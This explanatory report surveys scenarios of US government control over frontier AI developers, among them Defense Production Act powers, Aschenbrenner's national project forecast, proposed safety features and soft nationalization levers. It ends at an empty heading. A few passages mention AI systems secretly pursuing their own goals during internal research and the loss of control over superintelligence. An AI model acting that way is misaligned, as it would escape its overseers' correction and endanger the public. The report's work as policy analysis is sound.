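# Scenarios of Government Control over Advanced AI and Their Use in AI Safety Strategy

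## What government involvement can mean, and how scenarios are built

A few private companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments already buy from these companies and may come to supervise, direct or own them. Nobody knows how far this will go, so researchers and policy analysts write scenarios of how a state might gain control over advanced AI and what could follow. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use these scenarios to decide what to work on now.

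The example of a single team illustrates their planning problem. Suppose six people at a frontier developer spend a year on a test that shows whether a new model could help an attacker break into a power company's network. They write for the company's release committee, which decides whether the model goes on sale. Halfway through the year, a government ministry takes over that decision. The ministry has its own testers, its officials cannot share classified findings with the team, and they mostly want to know whether their own military could use the model. The test may be sound, but the people it was meant for no longer make the decision. The team would also waste the year if it prepared reports for a ministry that never stepped in.

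### Four kinds of involvement

How much of the team's work survives depends on what the ministry took over. "Government involvement" can mean ownership, control over development, authority over release, or use as a customer, and a state can have any one of these without the others.

Ownership means holding shares, which a government can do without running the company. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, including 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for state holdings in AI companies with capped or suspended voting rights, kept in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He worries that a government may be lenient with a company it partly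 owns.

Control over development is power over what a company trains and how. Requiring a permit for training runs above a certain size would be a small example. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors much stronger control, a coordinated global halt to dangerous AI development. Governments could enforce such a halt without owning a share in any company.

Release authority is the power to decide whether a model is available and to whom. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a company may sell a new drug, though it neither owns the company nor directs its laboratories. For AI, this power leaves a gap because a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two dangers of such internal use. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's control while secretly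 pursuing their own goals, or a few people with privileged access could use the systems to gather power unnoticed.

As a customer, the state buys the product and negotiates the terms. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology for unrestricted military use or lose its contract, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

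Kalash holds that nationalization usually starts with shares, subsidies, purchasing and vetoes rather than a seizure, and on that definition he thinks the nationalization of AI has already begun. Other writers use "soft nationalization" for control that a state gains step by step in this way while the companies stay private. The wide definition is reasonable as history, but it doesn't help the six testers because it covers changes that affect their work very differently. Their work may go on unchanged if the state buys 5 percent of their employer, but different people would read it as soon as the state took release authority.

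### The Defense Production Act

Nearly every discussion of how the American government could do any of this mentions the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Three parts of it remain in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes supporting powers to obtain information from businesses and to set up voluntary agreements among companies that, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes, antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The original act also let the president seize equipment and supplies, but that power had expired by 1953, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

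Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for vaccines and baby formula. President Biden invoked it in a 2023 order that required companies to share the results of AI safety tests with the government, and President Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term. In the dispute with Anthropic, officials threatened to use the act to give the military wider use of the company's products without the company's consent. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the law to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe. The act clearly lets the government buy as a priority customer, but whether it also lets the government dictate how a company builds a model is untested.

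Most of the Defense Production Act is also temporary. It expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A stopgap funding bill moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The president can declare a national emergency himself, so this would restrict him less than it appears to.

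### What safety work consists of

"Safety work" covers a range of jobs too, and they do not all have the same user.

- Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they really do. Whoever trains the model needs it.
- Capability evaluations are tests of what a model can do, above all of dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a biological weapon. The six testers do this.
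- Security of model weights is protection against theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer.
- A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them for regulators.
- Verification of agreements means ways for one party to check that another keeps its promises, for instance by inspecting data centers. It matters most when rival states or companies agree on limits.
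- Law and policy work settles who may give which orders, on what grounds, and who can challenge them.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how events could unfold. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict the most likely future. A forecast states what will happen, with a probability or a date, and events can prove it right or wrong. An example of a forecast is "There is a 5 percent chance that the US government will own most of a frontier developer by the end of 2030." A scenario might describe the government buying the company and testers then finding that they need security clearances to read their own results.

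The literature defines "scenario" loosely. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a review of techniques, found more than two dozen definitions. It also cites a typology that sorts scenarios by whether they answer "what will happen", "what can happen" or "how can a specific target be reached". An answer to the first question is a forecast. The distinction is useful because a forecast fails when events contradict it, while a scenario fails when its parts do not fit together or when it does not test the plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, accordingly sets plausibility as the standard for its scenarios and accepts that reality will never match them exactly.

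Adding detail to a plausible scenario makes it less probable. In a probability tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event, the chance of a whole path is the product of the chances along it. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Its author can defend every step and still expect the story not to come true. Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenarios at the RAND Corporation, reportedly said, "The most likely future isn't." Bishop and colleagues still consider the expected future worth writing as a scenario, since surprises change some of it but never all. A set of scenarios about state control of AI should therefore include one in which governments do roughly what they do now.

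### Five ways to build a scenario

Pierre Wack created the standard technique, named after Royal Dutch Shell, in the 1970s. The planner picks two open questions that drive the outcome, gives each two answers, and combines the answers into four futures. For AI, the questions might be whether a serious accident happens and whether one company has a clear lead.

| | One company far ahead | Several companies level |
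|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | The state takes charge of the leader | The state licenses every large model |
| No accident | The state depends on a single supplier | The state shops around and mostly leaves the companies alone |

The table is probably popular because it is easy to remember. But it leaves out wars and changes of president, which may matter just as much as the factors it includes.

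Morphological analysis allows more variables. The planner lists as many as seem to matter, writes the possible values of each in a column, and builds a scenario by taking one value from every column. The four kinds of involvement could serve as columns: the state owns nothing, a minority or everything; it leaves development alone, limits it or directs it; the company, a joint board or the state decides on release; and the state is a minor, a major or the only customer. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The planner then removes the inconsistent ones. If a state that is the only customer would never leave release to the company, nine combinations are removed and 72 remain. This step takes most of the work, and the result can be no better than the planner's judgments about which combinations are consistent.

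Backcasting starts from an outcome and works back to the present. Bishop and colleagues describe how John Anderson had NASA engineers imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter, then ask what technologies it would have required and what those would have required in turn. Applied to AI, the outcome might be that in 2035 the United States and China each confirm that the other trains no model above an agreed size. Inspectors would first need access to data centers, and before that both governments would need to know where the advanced chips were. The method is good for finding work that someone should start today, but it doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is.

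A dated narrative presents the events of a scenario in chronological order. For example, spies steal a company's model weights in March 2029, the government puts its own security officers in the building in May, and by November those officers are approving each training run. To date the events, the author has to decide what comes first and how long each step takes, which reveals gaps that a table doesn't show. Each added step also makes the whole scenario less likely, because the probabilities of the steps multiply.

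In a game, or tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers. For example, one player is the president, another runs an AI company, and a third represents China. The referee announces that an AI model has just shut down a regional power grid, and the president has ten minutes to decide whether to take control of the company. This kind of role play goes back to the war games of the 1950s, and emergency planners still use it. It is useful because players make moves that no single author would have written, though each run shows only how one group behaved on one afternoon.

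### Signposts and robust options

A planner who uses a set of scenarios has to prepare for several possible futures with one budget. Signposts help the planner decide when to act. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows which scenario is coming about. IBM built a version of backcasting on this idea, in which scientists name the breakthroughs that a scenario would require, and the client watches for them and acts when one occurs.

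An event helps distinguish between scenarios only if it is much more likely in one than in the others. Suppose a law requiring companies to get government approval before a release has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the state is on its way to full control, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Seeing the law then multiplies the odds of full control by six. A new defense contract is about equally likely either way, so seeing one barely changes the odds.

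When planners cannot wait for a signpost, they look for robust options, which do acceptably well in every scenario considered, even if they are best in none. The six testers might score three projects from 0 to 10. Advice written for the company's own committee scores 9 if the company keeps the release decision and 1 if the state takes it. Reports for the ministry score 1 and 9 in the same two cases. A published test method that anyone can run scores 6 in both. If *p* is the probability that the company keeps the decision, the advice scores 1 + 8*p* on average, so it beats the published method only when *p* is above 62.5 percent. The reports beat it only when *p* is below 37.5 percent. Between those values, the published method has the highest average score. A team that is surer of the outcome might still publish the method to avoid the risk of scoring 1.

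In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they should. The spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each take that ability away, and nobody may notice when it is lost for good. He therefore recommends steps to preserve it that he judges would require relatively little sacrifice today. These steps look robust because a government that never restrains AI development would lose little by taking them, but that depends on which scenarios are considered. Powers that let a government restrain AI companies could also help it dominate those companies, so a planner who takes seriously the scenario of a government abusing its control would have to count those powers as a drawback.

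## A single national project: the forecast and the plans made for it

The best-known forecast of state control over AI is that the US government will bring the country's frontier development into a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this forecast in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He expects companies to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at cognitive work, and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He finds it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco startup.

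Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive because he thinks the project will happen whether or not anyone wants it. He also favors it, since he considers the alternatives worse, but a reader can accept his forecast without sharing that preference.

### Why he expects it

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts with the pace of AI progress. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would widely automate software engineering and other office work. AI systems would then take over AI research itself, which he calls an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

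He thinks superintelligence would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. If so, officials would treat superintelligence more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

He argues that AI companies cannot stop China from stealing their research secrets and model weights. Keeping its spies out would take government vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and guarded data centers.

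He also does not trust startups with the decisions, because a chief executive in command of superintelligence could overthrow the government and competition would push companies to continue when they should stop. He imagines a week in which safety measurements look ambiguous, a three-month delay seems wise, and intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation is too slow for such choices and that only a government chain of command could make them.

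Aschenbrenner's last premise is that governments ignore a threat for a long time and then do a great deal at once, as the United States did with Covid in March 2020. The atomic bomb followed the same course. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects a frightening event to change minds, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of October 2026, it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

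### From concern to a single project

Most of these premises are empirical, such as whether capabilities will arrive on his schedule and whether spies can steal the weights. But whether a chief executive or a president should command superintelligence is partly a question of values.

The evidence for the empirical premises varies. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's premise about security has better support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't check that claim, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a more measured RAND finding that stopping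 a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. This finding supports government help with security, which is a much smaller step than a government project.

Even if every premise is true, the government could get the best models, control over who can access the weights, and a say in what companies do with them from several separate companies. Aschenbrenner compares the project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but those two firms compete with each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) lists how the state controls such contractors without owning them: it is their main buyer, decides who gets a security clearance, can block foreign investors, and places its own employees in their plants. The Covid comparison has the same weakness. Congress spent trillions,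 but the American vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, paid several competing manufacturers without merging any of them.

Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for a merger. Pooling chips and scientists would help to beat China, and a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing companies would find hard to do. These are reasons why a merger might be good, but a forecast also needs reasons why the companies would agree to merge and why Congress would pay for it. His only answer is that they will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and he leaves the details for "another day".

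The forecast depends heavily on this step, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI reaches the capabilities he describes by 2028, an 80 percent chance that officials then see it as a decisive weapon, and an 80 percent chance that they respond by getting deeply involved. The probability of deep involvement is then about 38 percent. If deep involvement leads to a single project in only 30 percent of cases, the forecast has a probability of about 12 percent, even though each earlier step was likely.

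A looser definition of "project" would raise that number. Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out literal nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll, but he expects something smoother, such as a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government under defense contracts. A core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. Companies could still sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. If a few large contracts with strict security conditions also counted as the project, the forecast would be quite likely to come true, but planners could learn little from it about who would make the decisions.

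### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made the same comparison, recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The recommendation is the first of the report's ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

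The recommended actions are more modest than the name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money. The secretary of defense would also give AI-related items a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority levels for government orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others. Neither action would merge the companies or give the government a share in them. The recommendation doesn't cover what to do if AGI proves unsafe.

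In *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, published the same day as the recommendation, a journalist called the evidence behind it threadbare. The recommendation shows that the idea of a project had reached official Washington by 2024, about two years before Aschenbrenner expected officials to take it up. But the commission is advisory and can't commit Congress to anything.

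### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the case for racing for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from it. They say it assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

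If Chinese leaders share these beliefs, an American project threatens their country's survival, and they have a reason to stop it before it finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers and chip factories. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. If China didn't understand what was at stake, there would be no race to win. Hiding the project would be very hard, given its energy use, supply chains and number of researchers. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

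Even if the project survives all this, it could lose control of a system able to overpower every army, which would be a catastrophe. The sudden jump in ability that makes the system militarily decisive also leaves little time to develop ways to control it. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have an advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

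Aschenbrenner's essay argues that a clear American lead would leave time for safety, and that an offer to share the peaceful benefits would give other countries a reason to stay out of the race. But Katzke and Futerman expect a clear lead to provoke an attack.

The better reply has to do with their game theory. They say that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes that the other will too. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, but their text makes the intention clear.)

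Let *q* be the probability that the other side holds back. The expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so with these payoffs a state needs very little trust in the other side to justify holding back.

A defender of racing should object to the score of 0 for being left behind. That is only one point worse than a race between both sides, even though the argument assumes that the loser lives at the mercy of an enemy with a decisive military advantage. If being left behind scores −50, a state should hold back only when *q* is above 86 percent, and it's hard to imagine a US president being that sure China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race between both sides should also score very badly. If that scores −40, the threshold falls to 56 percent. The dispute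 is therefore about how much worse it is to be left behind than for both sides to race, and how far the two states can trust each other.

One of their own examples illustrates this. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it counts the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. It will not build if an agreement with inspections cuts the chance of China building to below 10 percent, or if building carries a risk of war above about 11 percent, because the total risk of disaster from building then exceeds 20 percent.

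The chance of a working agreement depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is less hopeful because a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find at a data center, unlike uranium enrichment, which they can measure at a nuclear plant. She discusses controls built into AI chips, which could take several years to develop and deploy, although one proposal estimates that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But without better verification, a state that wanted a moratorium today would have to trust its rival more than it would like.

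### Seven safety features for a national project

Planners who think a national project could happen can work on making it less dangerous, whether or not they think it should happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accordingly includes a US National Project among its scenarios, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for the design of such a project. She assumes the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance but doesn't say how many there were or which ideas came from them, so the features are one researcher's informed proposal rather than an expert consensus.

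1. Information escalation protects against leaders hearing of a danger too late. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, the government's channel for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also take a disagreement to a panel of outsiders through a representative, without giving their names.

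2. Emergency pauses protect against a dangerous training run that continues because nobody nearby has the rank to stop it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. They might have to justify the halt within the hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. The president could order a halt too. At fixed checkpoints, for example before the project starts to use a new model internally, the team would have to present a safety case.

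3. A board with legal powers protects against project leaders approving their own work. Its members would be technical experts under civilian leadership, and an act of Congress would let them forbid a training run or an internal use. They could pass a safety case only by a supermajority. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy without being full members, and their advice was not binding.

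4. Audit and risk monitoring protect against rules that exist only on paper and against wishful thinking. An audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would have no part in deciding what to do, because people who want to go ahead may see less danger than there is.

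5. A verification project protects against being stuck in a race. A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries keep an agreement to limit AI. It could work outside the secret core of the project and with other countries, even rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988.

6. An intelligence and scenario planning division protects against racing an opponent who isn't there, and against improvising in a crisis. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The division would be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. It would write detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

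7. A plan for automated research protects against AI systems doing research faster than people can follow. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours on review. The plan would set a hard limit on the speed-up, say which decisions AI systems may never make, and list the safety research they should do.

A single project would make some of this easier because it could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and could lose its lead over China. The Commission asked for a project to win a race, and leaders appointed to do that would have a strong reason to weaken the board.

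The seven features also do little to stop the government from abusing its power. None would prevent a president from using a technically safe system against political opponents. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, and Hastings-Woodhouse puts most of the problem of concentrated power outside her report. Her plan against an insider coup covers only people within the project.

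Some of this work would be useful even without a national project. Private companies also need staff who can stop a training run and a way for warnings to reach senior leaders, and verification matters under any international agreement. But a draft law that gives the board its powers would mostly be wasted in that case.

### One project or several

Whether a merger would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen. The answer depends partly on how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

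A merger would end the race among American companies. Bostrom says this could matter because a developer with rivals close behind can't easily stop for a few months to test safeguards, since someone less careful would overtake it. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, the same merger would create a monopoly, with slower progress and less benefit to customers. The merger could also speed up the race with other countries. Bostrom thinks rival powers would have a stronger reason to build their own AGI if they faced an American Manhattan Project than if they faced companies in which they could own shares.

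The government has security resources that no company can buy, and one site is easier to guard than several. But a spy who got into that site could steal everything, and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman point out that one military attack could destroy the site. They also expect extreme security measures to drive away some of the best researchers.

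The risk of concentrated power is hard to judge because it exists with private companies as well as with a government project. Aschenbrenner thinks a government project would be safer, because courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for centuries. He warns that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the support of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. But AI could also replace soldiers, police and intelligence analysts, leaving nobody in government to refuse an illegal order.

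Secrecy would weaken the other checks. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Confirmation would help at the start, but senators wouldn't learn from it what the officials did afterwards. If several companies did the work under government supervision, at least some people outside the government would have the knowledge and the means to object. This seems the strongest argument against a single project, because such a project could reduce or increase racing and improve or weaken security.

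### The case for keeping AI companies private

Bostrom would rather avoid a national project. Under his model of open global investment, AI companies stay private, follow their home country's rules, and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The model could involve many companies or just one, so someone can favor a single developer without favoring state ownership.

His example is a single American company, of which any one foreign country might own up to 20 percent. Some shares would carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and the company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government would promise never to take over the company, but it could still forbid unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

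Bostrom prefers this model to a Manhattan Project for several reasons. Property law is well tested, while a new institution would have to prove itself under extreme pressure. Foreign investors would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. The company and the government could also check each other, making it harder for either to seize power. He considers the present arrangement a rough version of his model, since investors can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta. Much of his practical advice is therefore to resist moves away from it, especially nationalization.

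Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population and an American national project would give everyone else no share. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and about 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Both numbers are close to the maximum, though, and a poor farmer in Malawi would own nothing in either case. Bostrom hopes that governments and charities would buy shares on behalf of such people.

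Bostrom's model works poorly in the situation Aschenbrenner describes. If AI became a decisive weapon, the United States would probably restrict exports of its best systems, whoever owned shares in the company that built them. Bostrom accepts that rivals might therefore continue with their own projects. He also agrees that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and he suggests putting officials inside the company or forming a public-private partnership. Aschenbrenner would accept a similar joint venture as the form of his project. Their remaining disagreement is over who owns the company and whether the state can take it.

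Bostrom knows that a government's promise not to seize an AI company may not hold. To make a seizure harder, he suggests keeping some data centers abroad. He also considers giving foreign countries electronic keys, so that the American data centers would shut down if too many of those countries withdrew their approval. A president who saw AI as a decisive weapon would probably not agree to that. Bostrom's more realistic protection is that wealthy and influential Americans would own shares and fight to keep them. That may be enough while officials see AI companies as ordinary businesses. If they came to see superintelligence as Aschenbrenner does, the government could buy out the shareholders and take control anyway.

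## Soft nationalization: control through many policy levers

A government can gain control over AI companies without buying out their shareholders. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the US government to do this by using one policy lever after another as its worries about national security grow, though they don't recommend it. They published the paper for Convergence Analysis, a small think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, two months after Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single national project, which they consider unrealistic. In their view, safety planning critically needed a realistic model of the government's role, and nobody had yet supplied one.

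Their model starts from four observations:

1. Private American companies lead the development of frontier AI. Estimates at the time put Chinese models about 18 months behind and Chinese AI chips 5 to 10 years behind.
2. Advanced AI will matter greatly for national security. It could guide weapons without human control or make cyberattacks on infrastructure easier, and its developers could lose control of it.
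3. The US government gives high priority to military and technological superiority, especially over China.
4. The government will therefore take more control over frontier developers wherever national security is at stake.

The last of these is a conclusion drawn from the others. The best early support for it was the Biden administration's 2022 decision to restrict China's access to advanced chips, about a year before Biden's order on AI safety tests.

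Cheng and Katzke conclude that a government that cares most about staying ahead won't slow AI development unless its rivals agree to slow down too. This should worry anyone who hopes that state control will make AI safer, because officials who gain the power to stop a dangerous training run may have a strong reason not to use it. But a country can pursue superiority without racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that the dominant view in American politics favored a general technological lead over China.

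### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke sort the government's options into thirteen sets in four groups. Each set runs from mild options to strong ones.

| Group | Set | A mild option | A strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight | Regular data on usage and incidents | Officials permanently on site |
| | Management | Government advisers to company leaders | Government choice of key executives |
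| | Joint projects | One-off contracts | Transfer of key teams to a federal agency |
| Operational control | Development | Reports of large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
| | Uses | Reports of uses and misuse | A ban on particular uses |
| | Computing power | Reports of chips and cloud use | State ownership of large computing clusters |
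| Security and containment | Personnel | Security clearances | Government assignment of researchers to jobs |
| | Research | Secrecy for selected findings | Government ownership of discoveries |
| | Cybersecurity | Reports of security breaches | Compulsory security rules and test attacks by government agencies |
| | Containment | Isolated computers for testing | A federal off switch for running systems |
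| Financial ownership and control | Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | A full buyout |
| | Profits and taxes | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Many of the management levers have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and officials could work at an AI company in the same way. Cheng and Katzke cite the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government rescued in 2008, as a precedent for government influence over boards and executives.

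The operational levers affect what a company may train, whom it may serve and what customers may do with its models. A reporting duty leaves these decisions with the company, while a license lets the government veto them. If a federal agency became the sole distributor, it would decide which customers got a model, even though private shareholders still owned the developer.

Security levers can be harsh. Clearances would bring background checks and continuing monitoring, which defense contractors already accept. But for the government to assign leading researchers to jobs would amount to conscription, and Cheng and Katzke call such a policy unprecedented.

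The size of a government's shareholding in an AI company is a poor measure of its control. A "golden share" lets its holder veto major decisions, and governments have sometimes kept one after selling a state company. A single golden share could give the government more power over an AI company than an ordinary 25 percent stake. Another financial lever, a tax on unusually large AI profits, would raise money without giving officials any say over the models.

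"Soft nationalization" is a misleading name for the mild options. Most American industries face inspections and reporting duties, and nobody would call them nationalized. A co-author of the paper conceded this when a critic raised it. The name could also put off people who would accept monitoring under a plainer label. It fits better when several levers together let officials overrule a company on its most important decisions.

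If each of the 13 sets of levers had only three settings (unused, mild and strong), there would be 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million, possible packages. Because the model allows nearly all of them, it is hard to prove wrong. It would count against the model if the government suddenly seized a frontier developer without trying weaker levers first, or did nothing during a long period in which AI became far more dangerous.

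### Three scenarios for using the levers

Convergence Analysis promotes scenario planning because neither expert judgment nor forecasting has given reliable predictions about AI. Cheng and Katzke accordingly illustrate their model with three short scenarios of low, medium and high government control, without claiming that any of them is likely.

The low-control scenario begins in early 2027, when China and Saudi Arabia offer top AI researchers salaries of tens of millions of dollars a year, paid up front. American companies can't match this because they pay largely in shares that are hard to sell, and hundreds of researchers leave. In response, the US government bars key researchers from working for foreign organizations or traveling to certain countries. It puts permanent liaison officers in the leading companies to identify which researchers the rule should cover. It also funds joint research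 projects that pay researchers up front and direct their work toward American interests.

Control is low here from a company's point of view, but probably not from that of a researcher who may no longer take a job abroad. The liaison officers could also become more important than the travel rule, because officials who already work inside a company to draw up a list of names can easily start asking about its models.

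In the second scenario, American intelligence agencies discover in late 2029 that China is close to fielding swarms of drones that fight without human direction. The news leaks, and the public is alarmed. China has tied its AI laboratories closely to its arms industry, while the United States has mostly paid for exploratory research. The US government then makes AI companies devote substantial resources to military work. It requires security clearances for key staff, restricts exports of research, and places its own representatives on company boards. Because smugglers have evaded the earlier controls on advanced chips, it also requires permits to use or own them.

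Those representatives' job is to make sure the companies' work speeds up defense projects. They would push a company to go faster, so a government board seat wouldn't necessarily make it more careful.

The high-control scenario takes place in 2035. A biotech startup has developed an AI technique for modeling viruses in order to make vaccines. The technique also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, including some that target particular ethnic groups, and more than 100 laboratories worldwide could produce them from the designs. The government buys the startup at its current valuation and moves its staff into a national AI agency, where they need clearances and face travel limits. Only the government may use the startup's key technology. Outside the startup, the government bans further research on the technique, takes ownership of the related intellectual property, and requires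 licenses for similar work.

This is total nationalization, but of a startup the government can easily afford. It avoids most of the obstacles to taking over Google's or Microsoft's AI work, so it can't show whether the government would overcome them.

The government chooses levers to fit the problem. It restricts movement when researchers are leaving, takes charge of production when a rival pulls ahead, and bans a technique when too many people could misuse it. A planner who wants to guess which levers the government will use should ask what kind of shock would prompt them.

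None of the three scenarios starts with an AI system escaping its developer's control, although Cheng and Katzke list loss of control among the dangers that would concern the government. Officials would probably respond to such an event with the containment levers, including isolated testing and a federal off switch, but none of the three packages contains these. The omission matters for safety planning because the government would need alignment researchers most in this case.

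### An unfinished research program

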